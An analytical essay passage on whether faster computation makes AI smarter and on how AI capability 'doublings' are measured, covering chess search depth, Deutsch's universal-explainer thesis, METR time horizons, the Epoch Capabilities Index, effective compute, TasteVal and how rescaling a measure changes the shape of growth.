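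The dog example makes it plausible that speeding up a mind mostly produces more of what it already does. How much this matters for AI depends on which mind we speed up. Vinge noted that a dog's mind might do much better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions that AI could differ from the dog by representing problems better than we do, or by being a copy of a human brain. A fast copy of a human chess player would already know how to play chess.

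### Speeding up the agent, the environment or both

The effect of speed also depends on what else speeds up. Hutter considers an agent that acts in an environment and gets information back from it.

Speeding up an agent and its environment by the same factor doesn't change how they interact. If a simulated world and the people in it sped up together, those people would have the same thoughts and conversations as before. They would notice the change only if they could see the outside world, where everyone would seem to have slowed down. A huge increase in computing power could therefore leave everyone in the simulation no more intelligent than before.

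If the environment speeds up but the agent does not, the agent gets more information for each action it takes. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who suddenly start responding quickly. The agent's decisions become better informed, but it has less time to think about each one, and there is a limit to how much information it can use.

If the agent speeds up but its environment doesn't, it can think for longer about each observation. It should make better decisions, but it gets fewer new facts for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects a limit here too, though he finds this less clear. A detective with a year to think between clues would solve some cases sooner, but still couldn't identify a thief who left no clues.

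We could also use the extra computing power to add more agents, but that wouldn't make each agent more intelligent. Hutter sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve when more individuals take part, although a larger society might invent things faster, and an ant colony does seem more intelligent than an ant.

Extra speed helps a program only if it uses the speed well. Some search and planning programs keep improving their answers when they have more time, while many learning programs stop improving before they reach the best answer. Hutter also asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent, but he leaves the question open. The faster program is more intelligent if intelligence means doing well before a deadline, but not if it means what a program can eventually work out.

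Hutter describes a situation in which we could tell whether a society differs from ours only in speed. If humans are not far below the upper limit of intelligence, people could record a very fast society and understand it by playing the recording in slow motion. If they watched patiently and still couldn't follow it, the society would have to differ in more than speed.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

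In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated whether speed alone could amount to superintelligence. Pinker thought people used "general intelligence" to name a magical power to solve any problem, without saying how it would work. Aaronson admitted he had no definition of superintelligence, but he offered the example of a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, he said, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, together with thousands of copies, and thought they would soon become the main intellectual force on earth.

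A thousand times the speed and a thousand copies both have a clear meaning, so the example doesn't require placing Einstein on a scale of intelligence.

Pinker replied that the AI of the time was not heading toward a simulated Einstein. He added that Einstein was brilliant only at some things, so a faster Einstein would also have produced his naive political proposals faster. Science depends on experiments too, so a project that needs a year of thought and a year of waiting for results would still take just over a year if the thinking went a thousand times faster. Pinker argued that a thousandfold speedup would hardly help a search through all possible scientific theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. Scientists succeed by searching in the right places, which depends on the quality of their intelligence.

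Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would already be as good as the real one at searching in the right places. A commenter objected that a search that runs a thousand times faster finishes a thousand times sooner. This is correct, but it doesn't refute Pinker. Suppose a program tries every theory in order of length, and each extra bit doubles the number of theories to try. If the program ran a thousand times faster, it could reach theories only about ten bits longer in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the number of theories by 1,024.

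The computer scientist Ernest Davis, commenting on the exchange, imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity and atomic theory. He expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. Davis agreed that a sped-up Einstein might have produced his 1905 papers within a day, but thought nobody could be confident about how much more Einstein would have produced. Aaronson thought it would be radical to claim that a thousand years at Einstein's peak would have added little. Nobody has worked at their peak for a thousand years, so we have no direct evidence either way.

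The argument continued a month later in Aaronson's post *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker compared superintelligence to a comic-book hero's superpowers. He argued that steroids increase strength and speed, but nobody could become Superman by taking more of them. He added that since the 1970s, simple programs had beaten humans at parts of IQ tests, such as remembering strings of digits, without helping to cure cancer. Aaronson now described a superintelligence as exceeding von Neumann in understanding and insight as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He thought we could recognize such a being if we met one. But unlike the fast Einstein, this description compares two gaps in quality that have no unit of measurement.

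Aaronson also argued that human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of what is physically possible. The width of the birth canal and the need for energy restricted the brain's size, and it didn't evolve to do advanced mathematics. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), listing limits on the brain's number of cells, signaling speed, memory and reliability. Most of these are quantities, so a machine could greatly exceed us in all of them even if no intelligence could differ from ours in kind.

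### What a doubling buys in chess

Chess is a simple example of a search in which extra speed helps very little. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a brute-force program has to examine about 35<sup>*d*</sup> positions to look *d* moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move.

1. A program that can examine *N* positions in the time allowed therefore reaches a depth of log *N* / log 35.
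2. Doubling its speed doubles *N*, which adds log 2 / log 35, or about 0.2 of a move.
3. Looking one whole move further takes 35 times the speed, which is slightly more than five doublings.

A better algorithm improves this exchange rate. A standard method called alpha–beta search skips moves that can't affect the program's choice. Once the program finds a reply strong enough to rule out a move, it can skip the other replies. If it tries the best moves first, it examines only about the square root of the number of positions it would otherwise have to, as if there were about six legal moves instead of 35.

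| Increase in speed | Extra moves of depth, brute force | Extra moves of depth, alpha–beta at its best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 35 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |

A program that looks six moves ahead by brute force could look about twelve moves ahead with alpha–beta search on the same computer. To match this by brute force, it would need to run about 1.8 billion times faster.

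The physicist David Deutsch (2019) goes further in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, claiming that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design came from focusing the search more narrowly on promising moves. That is too strong, because faster computers also helped, but it explains why speed alone would have achieved so little.

Skeptics can also underestimate how much better algorithms will become. In a comment reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), Aaronson recalled once ridiculing the idea that human-level AI would emerge when computers matched the brain's computing power. He had thought researchers might need centuries or millennia to work out how to use that power. He admitted that he had completely failed to predict the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Walsh and Pinker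 are right that speed alone is not enough, but we can infer little from this about how much speed will help once people find a better method.

### Humans as universal explainers

Deutsch thinks that no machine could differ from us in kind. His argument has five steps.

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate the computations of any other computer, given enough time and memory.
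3. The human brain is such a computer.
4. Humans can therefore think anything that an AI can think, apart from limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can give humans the same speed and memory.

The online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond us just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch says that if the obstacle is speed or memory, we can use computers, as we have long used pencil and paper. If no such aid could ever help, he thinks Rees's claim amounts to saying that the world has no explanation, which is like appealing to the supernatural. In Deutsch's view, humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone could explain. If Deutsch is right, weak superhumanity in Vinge's sense is possible but strong superhumanity isn't.

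*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes a similar view of the brain's generality to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. The paper questions whether human brains are universal computers. It adds that, with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that they feel general only because they can't see their blind spots.

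Speed alone can severely limit what a mind can do in practice. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Someone who imitated it with pencil and paper, at one operation a second, would need about 32 million years to work through one second of thought. The imitation is possible in principle, but no human could use it to understand anything.

Memory creates a similar difficulty. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy compares people, who can hold roughly seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that could hold a trillion. He accepts that people with infinite time might follow all the machine's explanations, but argues that in practice they would fail to comprehend some of them. We could write the trillion items down, but we could still think about only a few at once.

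A commenter in the online discussion added that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. A young child could learn the rules for manipulating the symbols in advanced mathematics and follow them correctly without knowing what they were for. Deutsch can reply that the child could grow up and learn the subject. The commenter granted that an enhanced version of himself might one day understand anything, but doubted that that version could explain everything to him as he is now.

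The comparison with apes raises a harder problem. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (transcript in *David Deutsch*) that an ape's brain could in principle run a human mind, after very intricate changes to its neurons. The important difference between apes and humans would then be their programs. But if an ape can have suitable hardware and still be unable to understand quantum theory, having such hardware doesn't prove that we can understand everything. Deutsch also has to show that no program could be better than ours at explaining things, except by being faster or having more memory. His claim that explanation is universal would rule out a better program, but it goes well beyond what we know about computers.

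Patel raised a related objection about humans. According to one literacy survey, more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driver's license. Patel asked whether those adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except in cases such as brain damage, they could learn what they needed if they acquired the right culture and wanted to. Like Macphail's hypothesis about animals, this view is hard to test because its defenders can blame any failure on missing knowledge or motivation.

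### Differences of degree that become differences in kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accepted that human and animal brains are biologically continuous, but argued that only humans can reason systematically about abstract relations. Many animals can learn to pick out two matching pictures. Humans can also see that a pair of matching circles is like a pair of matching trees, even though the pairs have only that relation in common. Penn and colleagues thought this ability affects almost every area of human thought, and that neither language nor culture alone explains it.

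The two positions are closer than they sound. Penn and colleagues described the discontinuity they proposed as a difference in "the degree to which" humans and animals can approximate such reasoning. A gradual increase can also produce an entirely new ability.

For example, a machine that checks the brackets in a formula by reading it once from left to right has to remember how many are still open. With three bits of memory it can count from 0 to 7, so it can't check a formula with eight brackets open at once, however long it works. A fourth bit lets it count to 15. On that formula, one extra bit of memory makes a difference in kind. The smaller machine can check the formula too if we let it write on paper. Deutsch counts the paper as part of what a human can do, while his critics want to know what the human understands without it.

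Extra speed can't produce a difference in kind in this strict sense, because a slower machine that follows the same steps will eventually finish. But it can produce new abilities when there is a deadline. Yampolskiy mentions the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognize live speech. If a program takes two seconds to process each second of speech, it falls further behind as the speaker continues, but at twice the speed it just keeps up. The slower computer could still transcribe a recording.

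A chess program's speed may double several times with no visible difference in its play. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves, which takes seven turns counting both players. A brute-force program that can search exactly six turns ahead within the time limit won't find the checkmate. After five doublings of its speed, it still can't quite finish searching the seventh turn. After the sixth, it finds the checkmate. Someone who saw only the program's moves would think it had suddenly acquired a new ability, although its speed had been doubling steadily.

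## What is doubling when AI capability is said to double

Reports of AI progress now contain many doublings, and researchers usually define what they measured, such as the length of tasks, computing power or the hours of experiments a model needs. Each of these has a unit and a true zero. Describing them as doublings of capability or intelligence is a problem, because doubling one quantity may produce only a small gain in another. A brute-force chess program, for example, has to double its speed about five times to look one move further ahead.

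### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known doubling is in the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express AI ability in human terms, because a benchmark score of 70 per cent doesn't show what a system can do in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation.

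1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, do most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
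3. The AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve gives the odds of success as (*h*/*t*)<sup>*b*</sup>, where *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time a human needs, and *b* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. When *b* is 1, this is Rasch's model of test questions, with the horizon as the ability and human time as the difficulty.

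| Time a human needs | Success rate with a 1-hour horizon | Success rate with a 2-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 11% |

In this example, doubling the horizon doubles the odds of success on every task, but the success rate rises by 17 percentage points on a one-hour task and by only 5 on a 16-hour task. The table also shows that the horizon depends on the required success rate. If the system must succeed 80 per cent of the time, the first horizon is 15 minutes instead of an hour.

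Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the best models of March 2025 had reached about an hour. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. We can't calculate how much the horizon grew by dividing 27 hours by one hour, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. METR needed the new tasks because it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the old ones.

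Changing the tasks doesn't always change the results much. When METR (2026) made a smaller update in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new figures mostly fell within the margins of error of the old ones. But we can't tell from that update whether the much longer tasks added since then measure the same thing.

### Ten times longer and ten times smarter

A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months doubles three and a third times in a year, so it grows about tenfold. Tenfold growth in a measure of AI capability does not necessarily mean that AI has become ten times smarter. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described METR's earlier trend as if the two were the same, reporting that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months.

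A task that takes ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard. A novel may take fifty times as long to write as a short story, but a novelist isn't fifty times as good a writer as someone who only writes stories. The novelist may just be better at keeping track of a plot and noticing mistakes before they spread.

In a simplified model, a modest improvement can lengthen the horizon a great deal. Suppose an AI system has a 90 per cent chance of completing each hour of work without a fatal mistake. It then has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of about 6.6 hours, which is its horizon. If its chance of completing each hour rises to 99 per cent, its horizon rises to about 69 hours. The system now makes a tenth as many fatal mistakes, but its hourly success rate is only 1.1 times what it was. Either ratio fairly describes the improvement. A system that never made a fatal mistake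 would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely intelligent.

Equal ratios of human time also don't appear to be equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, but outside that range, difficulty rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So even if horizons double at regular intervals, the systems might be improving faster in one year than in another.

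### METR's own cautions

The hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of tasks, and METR notes that they don't measure how long a model can work by itself. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, reports a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The model may finish a task of that difficulty in much less time, because AI systems are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete.

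METR also times people who have never seen the project before and gives them the same instructions as the AI. An engineer who already knew the code might need far less time, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. METR doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. Solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

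A system with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied from one attempt to the next on the rest. The 50 per cent figure is therefore little help in predicting whether GPT-5 can do a particular job of this length, because the answer depends mostly on the job.

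METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, because they involve other people and a computer can't score the results. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and their performance fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

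### Criticisms of the trend

Despite these cautions, people have used the chart to predict when AI will take over most intellectual work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting very rapid progress, called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Critics have asked whether the horizons are accurate and whether they apply outside METR's tasks.

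The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human timings. METR treats the average successful time for a task as exact, even when only a few people attempted it or nobody succeeded. If these times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

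This is what we should expect from a ratio scale. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles too, and the time between doublings stays the same. An error would change the trend only if it affected short and long tasks by different proportions. ErnestScribbler identified a possible error of this kind but lacked the data to test it. If METR hired stronger people for the longer, harder tasks, its recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than the people who did the easy ones would have needed. Correcting this would increase the times for long tasks and make recent progress look faster.

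Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons greatly overstate AI's ability to do real work. Naam took figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies and compared them with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for models of similar general ability. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

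Ratios this large are a good reason not to read "27 hours" as 27 hours of ordinary office work. They don't prove that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since METR also expects horizons to be very different for different kinds of work. Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart suggests, is more damaging to the extrapolations. If the gap were a constant factor of 33, a forecaster could correct for it by adding five doublings, or about a year and a half at METR's latest rate, but no fixed delay would work if the gap keeps growing.

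In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) thinks the problem goes beyond any one chart. To say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down, we would need an interval scale of capability, and Lewis argues that none exists. We can measure only things related to capability, and the relation may differ across the scale. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but a small difference in score might be a large difference in capability, or the reverse.

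This is a strong objection to graphs labeled "capability", but it is weaker against someone who only wants to know when AI will be able to complete a month-long programming project, because that person cares about project length and not about a hidden quantity behind it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI tries to measure general capability by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Averaging the results isn't enough, because few models have results on every benchmark, and older benchmarks are too easy to separate new models while newer ones are too hard for old models. The ECI instead uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

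The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>), an S-shaped curve that passes 50 per cent where the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The method finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models scored on both models' benchmarks, just as a club chess player can be compared with the world champion through games against players in between.

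The zero on this index is arbitrary, so we can't use it to say that one model is twice as capable as another. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. If it had chosen 10 and 30 instead, GPT-5 would have three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, but every predicted benchmark result would be the same.

Differences are more informative than ratios here, but the effect of a given difference depends on the benchmark. If a model gains seven points on the index, its odds of success roughly double on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and quadruple on one with a slope of 0.2. Rasch's model would give a single odds ratio for that gain. The ECI doesn't, because it lets the slope vary to fit benchmarks whose scores rise at different speeds.

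The equal steps also depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose. A different curve could stretch the top of the scale and fit the same results equally well, if the difficulties were stretched with it. A straight line on a graph of the ECI therefore shows steady progress only if Epoch's curve is the right one, and we have no independent way to check that. The index is still useful for ranking models and predicting their scores on benchmarks they haven't been tested on.

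### Effective compute

Another approach measures what goes into a model. Developers can improve a model by using more computing power or better training methods, and "effective compute" combines the two in one number. It is the computing power that an older reference method would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a laboratory uses four times as much computing power, and its new method needs only a third as much as the reference method to reach the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold.

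Computing power has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that effective compute has doubled. It means that the old method would have needed twice the computing power to match the new model. The new model may be only slightly better. Suppose its error rate is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling effective compute then removes only about 3.4 per cent of its errors, and halving the errors takes 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase in effective compute.

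Even as a measure of inputs, effective compute depends on the size of the training run used for comparison, because some new methods help large models much more than small ones. A method might halve the computing power needed for a small training run but cut it by nine tenths for a large one. It would then count as one doubling at the small scale and more than three at the large scale. If the old method could never produce the new model's abilities, however large the training run, no amount of computing power would be equivalent, and effective compute could not measure the improvement.

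A similar quantity describes trained AI systems. Ord points out that several recent economic models of self-improving AI measure how efficiently the AI uses computing power, which avoids having to measure intelligence. In these models, total AI labor equals computing power multiplied by efficiency. If an AI system needs half as much computing power to do the same work, a company can run twice as many copies on the same machines, which doubles the amount of labor without making any copy smarter.

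Ord therefore thinks these models describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. They still matter for AI risk, because a very large workforce of human-level AIs could accomplish a great deal. Ord regards the models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but this leaves open how to model that increase in intelligence.

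### Research efficiency in TasteVal

Measures of inputs leave out whether a model uses computing power wisely. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one form of this, which they call experimental research taste, meaning how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test described the experiments it wanted. A second AI model, the same one throughout, wrote the code and ran the experiments on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

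Jaffe and Sherburn define twice the taste as reaching the same score with half the chip time. If the expert's best result took 40 hours of chip time and a model matched it after 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. This ratio is clear, like the one between two programs' practice games, because it compares amounts of chip time, and the score only determines when to stop counting.

They also calculated a "performance multiplier" from the final scores, setting a deliberately weak solution at 0 and the expert's result at 1. A model that improves on the weak solution by one and a half times as much as the expert did has a performance multiplier of 1.5.

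| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Chip time needed to reach the same score | Final score, whatever the chip time |
| Doubling time | 3.0 months since December 2025 (14.0 months before) | 14.6 months since 2023 |
| Growth in a year at the latest rate | 16-fold | 1.8-fold |

These very different trends come from the same models doing the same tasks. Progress sped up sharply in December 2025 by one measure, but Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant change of pace by the other.

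The compute multiplier and the performance multiplier can differ because improvements get harder to find as an experimenter goes on. In an invented example, every doubling of chip time adds 0.1 to the score, and after 40 hours the expert has reached 1.0 and a model has reached 1.3. The model reached 1.0 three doublings earlier, after 5 hours, so its compute multiplier is 8 but its performance multiplier is only 1.3. When progress on a task is slow, a small lead in the final score corresponds to a large saving in time.

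Neither number is the real rate of improvement. A company with a fixed supply of chips and a target to reach cares about the time saved, while one that needs the best possible result by a deadline cares about the final score. The performance multiplier also depends on which weak solution counts as zero. Suppose the score is an error rate, and the weak solution gets 4.0, the expert 3.0 and the model 2.5. The multiplier is then 1.5, but it would have been 2 if Jaffe and Sherburn had picked a weak solution that got 3.5.

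The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. That number applies only to these tasks, experts and amount of chip time, and the multipliers for individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. The multiplier also counts only chip time. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 and an average expert's run cost $9,123, so the model's advantage would be much larger in money terms.

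Its advantage might be smaller in ordinary research, where nobody provides a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the compute multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts always had the scores, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model compares with them.

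The tests may also miss some of what makes research succeed. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 model-written solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so 40 hours on a set problem may be too little time for anyone to show this kind of ability.

TasteVal shows that the relationship between two measures of AI progress can change. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch index. Since then, it has doubled with every 4.6 points, so each point has corresponded to a much larger improvement in research efficiency than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concluded that a moderate rise in the index had led to a big increase in the research labor that AI provides. Someone who looked only at the index could have missed how much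 had changed.

### How much one number leaves out

The case for a single number is that it predicts most of a model's benchmark scores, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), a single factor accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores across a large set of models. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) tested 29 models on 27 tasks and thought three factors described the results better: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling.

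A dominant factor appears partly because the models being compared are very unequal. If we tested children between the ages of 3 and 18, vocabulary, running speed and arithmetic would all rise together, and one number would predict most of the results. Among 10-year-olds alone, the fastest runners wouldn't necessarily know the most words. Similarly, a tiny model from 2019 is worse than a leading model of 2026 at nearly everything, so including both in a comparison makes scores on different tests look closely connected. The single factor is least helpful for choosing between two leading models, because their overall abilities are similar.

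If two leading models have the same score on the Epoch index, one might still do much better than the other on an employer's work. The same score means only that the models do about equally well on the benchmarks taken together. One could be stronger at mathematics and the other at following long instructions, and the employer may need only one of these strengths.

There is evidence that models are weakest where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing tests, however. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. We can't compare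 the speed of that improvement with the doubling of the time horizon, because these grades rank performance without measuring how much it improved. The article also reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on real tasks from OpenAI employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check. People disagree about how to interpret that difference.

Models can be uneven even within a single research project. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50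 per cent of the time, and human researchers agree with the answers about 77 per cent of the time. TasteVal gives every model its research problem in advance, so a model could double its score several times without getting better at choosing what to work on.

An average score can also hide how consistent a model is. Suppose two models each get 95 per cent of a set of easy questions right on a single try. The first always fails the same questions, while the second has a 5 per cent chance of failing any question on each try. If a question counts only when a model gets it right five times in a row, the first model still scores 95 per cent, but the second scores about 77 per cent.

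These models would get the same score on a benchmark that allows one try per question. But users could learn which questions not to give the first model, while they would have to check every answer from the second.

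## How the choice of measure changes the shape of growth

In TasteVal, two reasonable measures of the same models on the same tasks gave doubling times of 3.0 and 14.6 months. Rescaling a measure can make an even bigger difference, because it can turn steady growth into accelerating growth even though the AI systems haven't changed.

### One history, three curves

Suppose a measure A of AI ability starts at 1 and doubles every year. We could instead report the base-2 logarithm of A, or 2 to the power A. All three measures rank the systems in the same order.

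| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | linear |
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | exponential |
| 2 to the power A | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | faster than exponential |

A short derivation shows how the rate of growth changes when we rescale A.

1. Let the new measure be B = φ(A), where φ is a smooth function that always rises.
2. When A gains a small amount, B gains that amount multiplied by φ′(A), the slope of φ at the current value of A.
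3. So the growth rate of B is φ′(A) times the growth rate of A.

Because A doubles every year, it grows at a rate of A ln 2 per year, where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of the base-2 logarithm at A is 1/(A ln 2). Multiplying the two gives the logarithm's growth rate, which is always one unit a year because the slope falls in proportion as A's growth speeds up.

For A, the slope is 1, so the growth rate is unchanged. For C = 2<sup>A</sup>, the slope is C ln 2, and C grows at a rate of C ln 2 × A ln 2. Since A ln 2 is the natural logarithm of C, this equals 0.69 × C ln C. The percentage growth rate of C therefore rises as C rises.

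Squaring a measure or taking its square root has a milder effect. If A grows at a rate of kA<sup>r</sup>, the same rule shows that B = A<sup>p</sup>, for any positive p, grows at a rate proportional to B<sup>1 + (r − 1)/p</sup>. The new exponent is 1 when r is 1 and above 1 when r is above 1, so exponential growth stays exponential and hyperbolic growth stays hyperbolic. People who disagree only about whether to square their measure will therefore agree about which kind of growth they are seeing, though they may not if they disagree about whether to take its logarithm.

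### Thorstad's sublinearity argument

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, so doubling the power less than doubles the intelligence. Computer hardware has improved exponentially for decades, but Thorstad says this has brought linear improvement at best on almost any measure of performance.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of computing power and performance in five fields.

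| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Data points | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 more Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points on a 100-point score | 5 | 87% |
| BP's offshore oil wells | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 33 | 85% |

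Thorstad also considers what would follow if intelligence were proportional to hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible.

The figure of 33 million depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If intelligence were proportional to the square root of the number of transistors, it would have grown about 5,700-fold. If intelligence were the base-10 logarithm of the number of transistors, it would have grown 3.1-fold, or 14.8-fold if we counted transistors in thousands. So the implausible result counts against the idea that intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, but it doesn't show that intelligence grew linearly.

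Thorstad makes a better point that people who accept the 33 million figure have to explain why a large increase on their scale would give a machine extraordinary powers. A thousandfold increase is only ten doublings, and chips went through 25 between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, "a thousand times more intelligent than a human" may describe a much smaller advantage than it seems.

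Thorstad concludes that if intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, it can grow exponentially only if computing power grows faster than exponentially. This doesn't follow. The square root is sublinear, but if computing power grows a hundredfold every decade, its square root still grows exponentially, by tenfold every decade. Thorstad's conclusion requires a weaker relationship, such as a logarithmic one, in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed amount to intelligence.

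The data don't clearly favor a logarithmic relationship. Thompson and colleagues also tried power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing power changes performance by a fixed percentage. These fit about as well overall, though better for Go and slightly worse for weather. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. A linear decline of about 0.06 °F a year describes this period almost as accurately as an exponential decline that halves the error roughly every 47 years.

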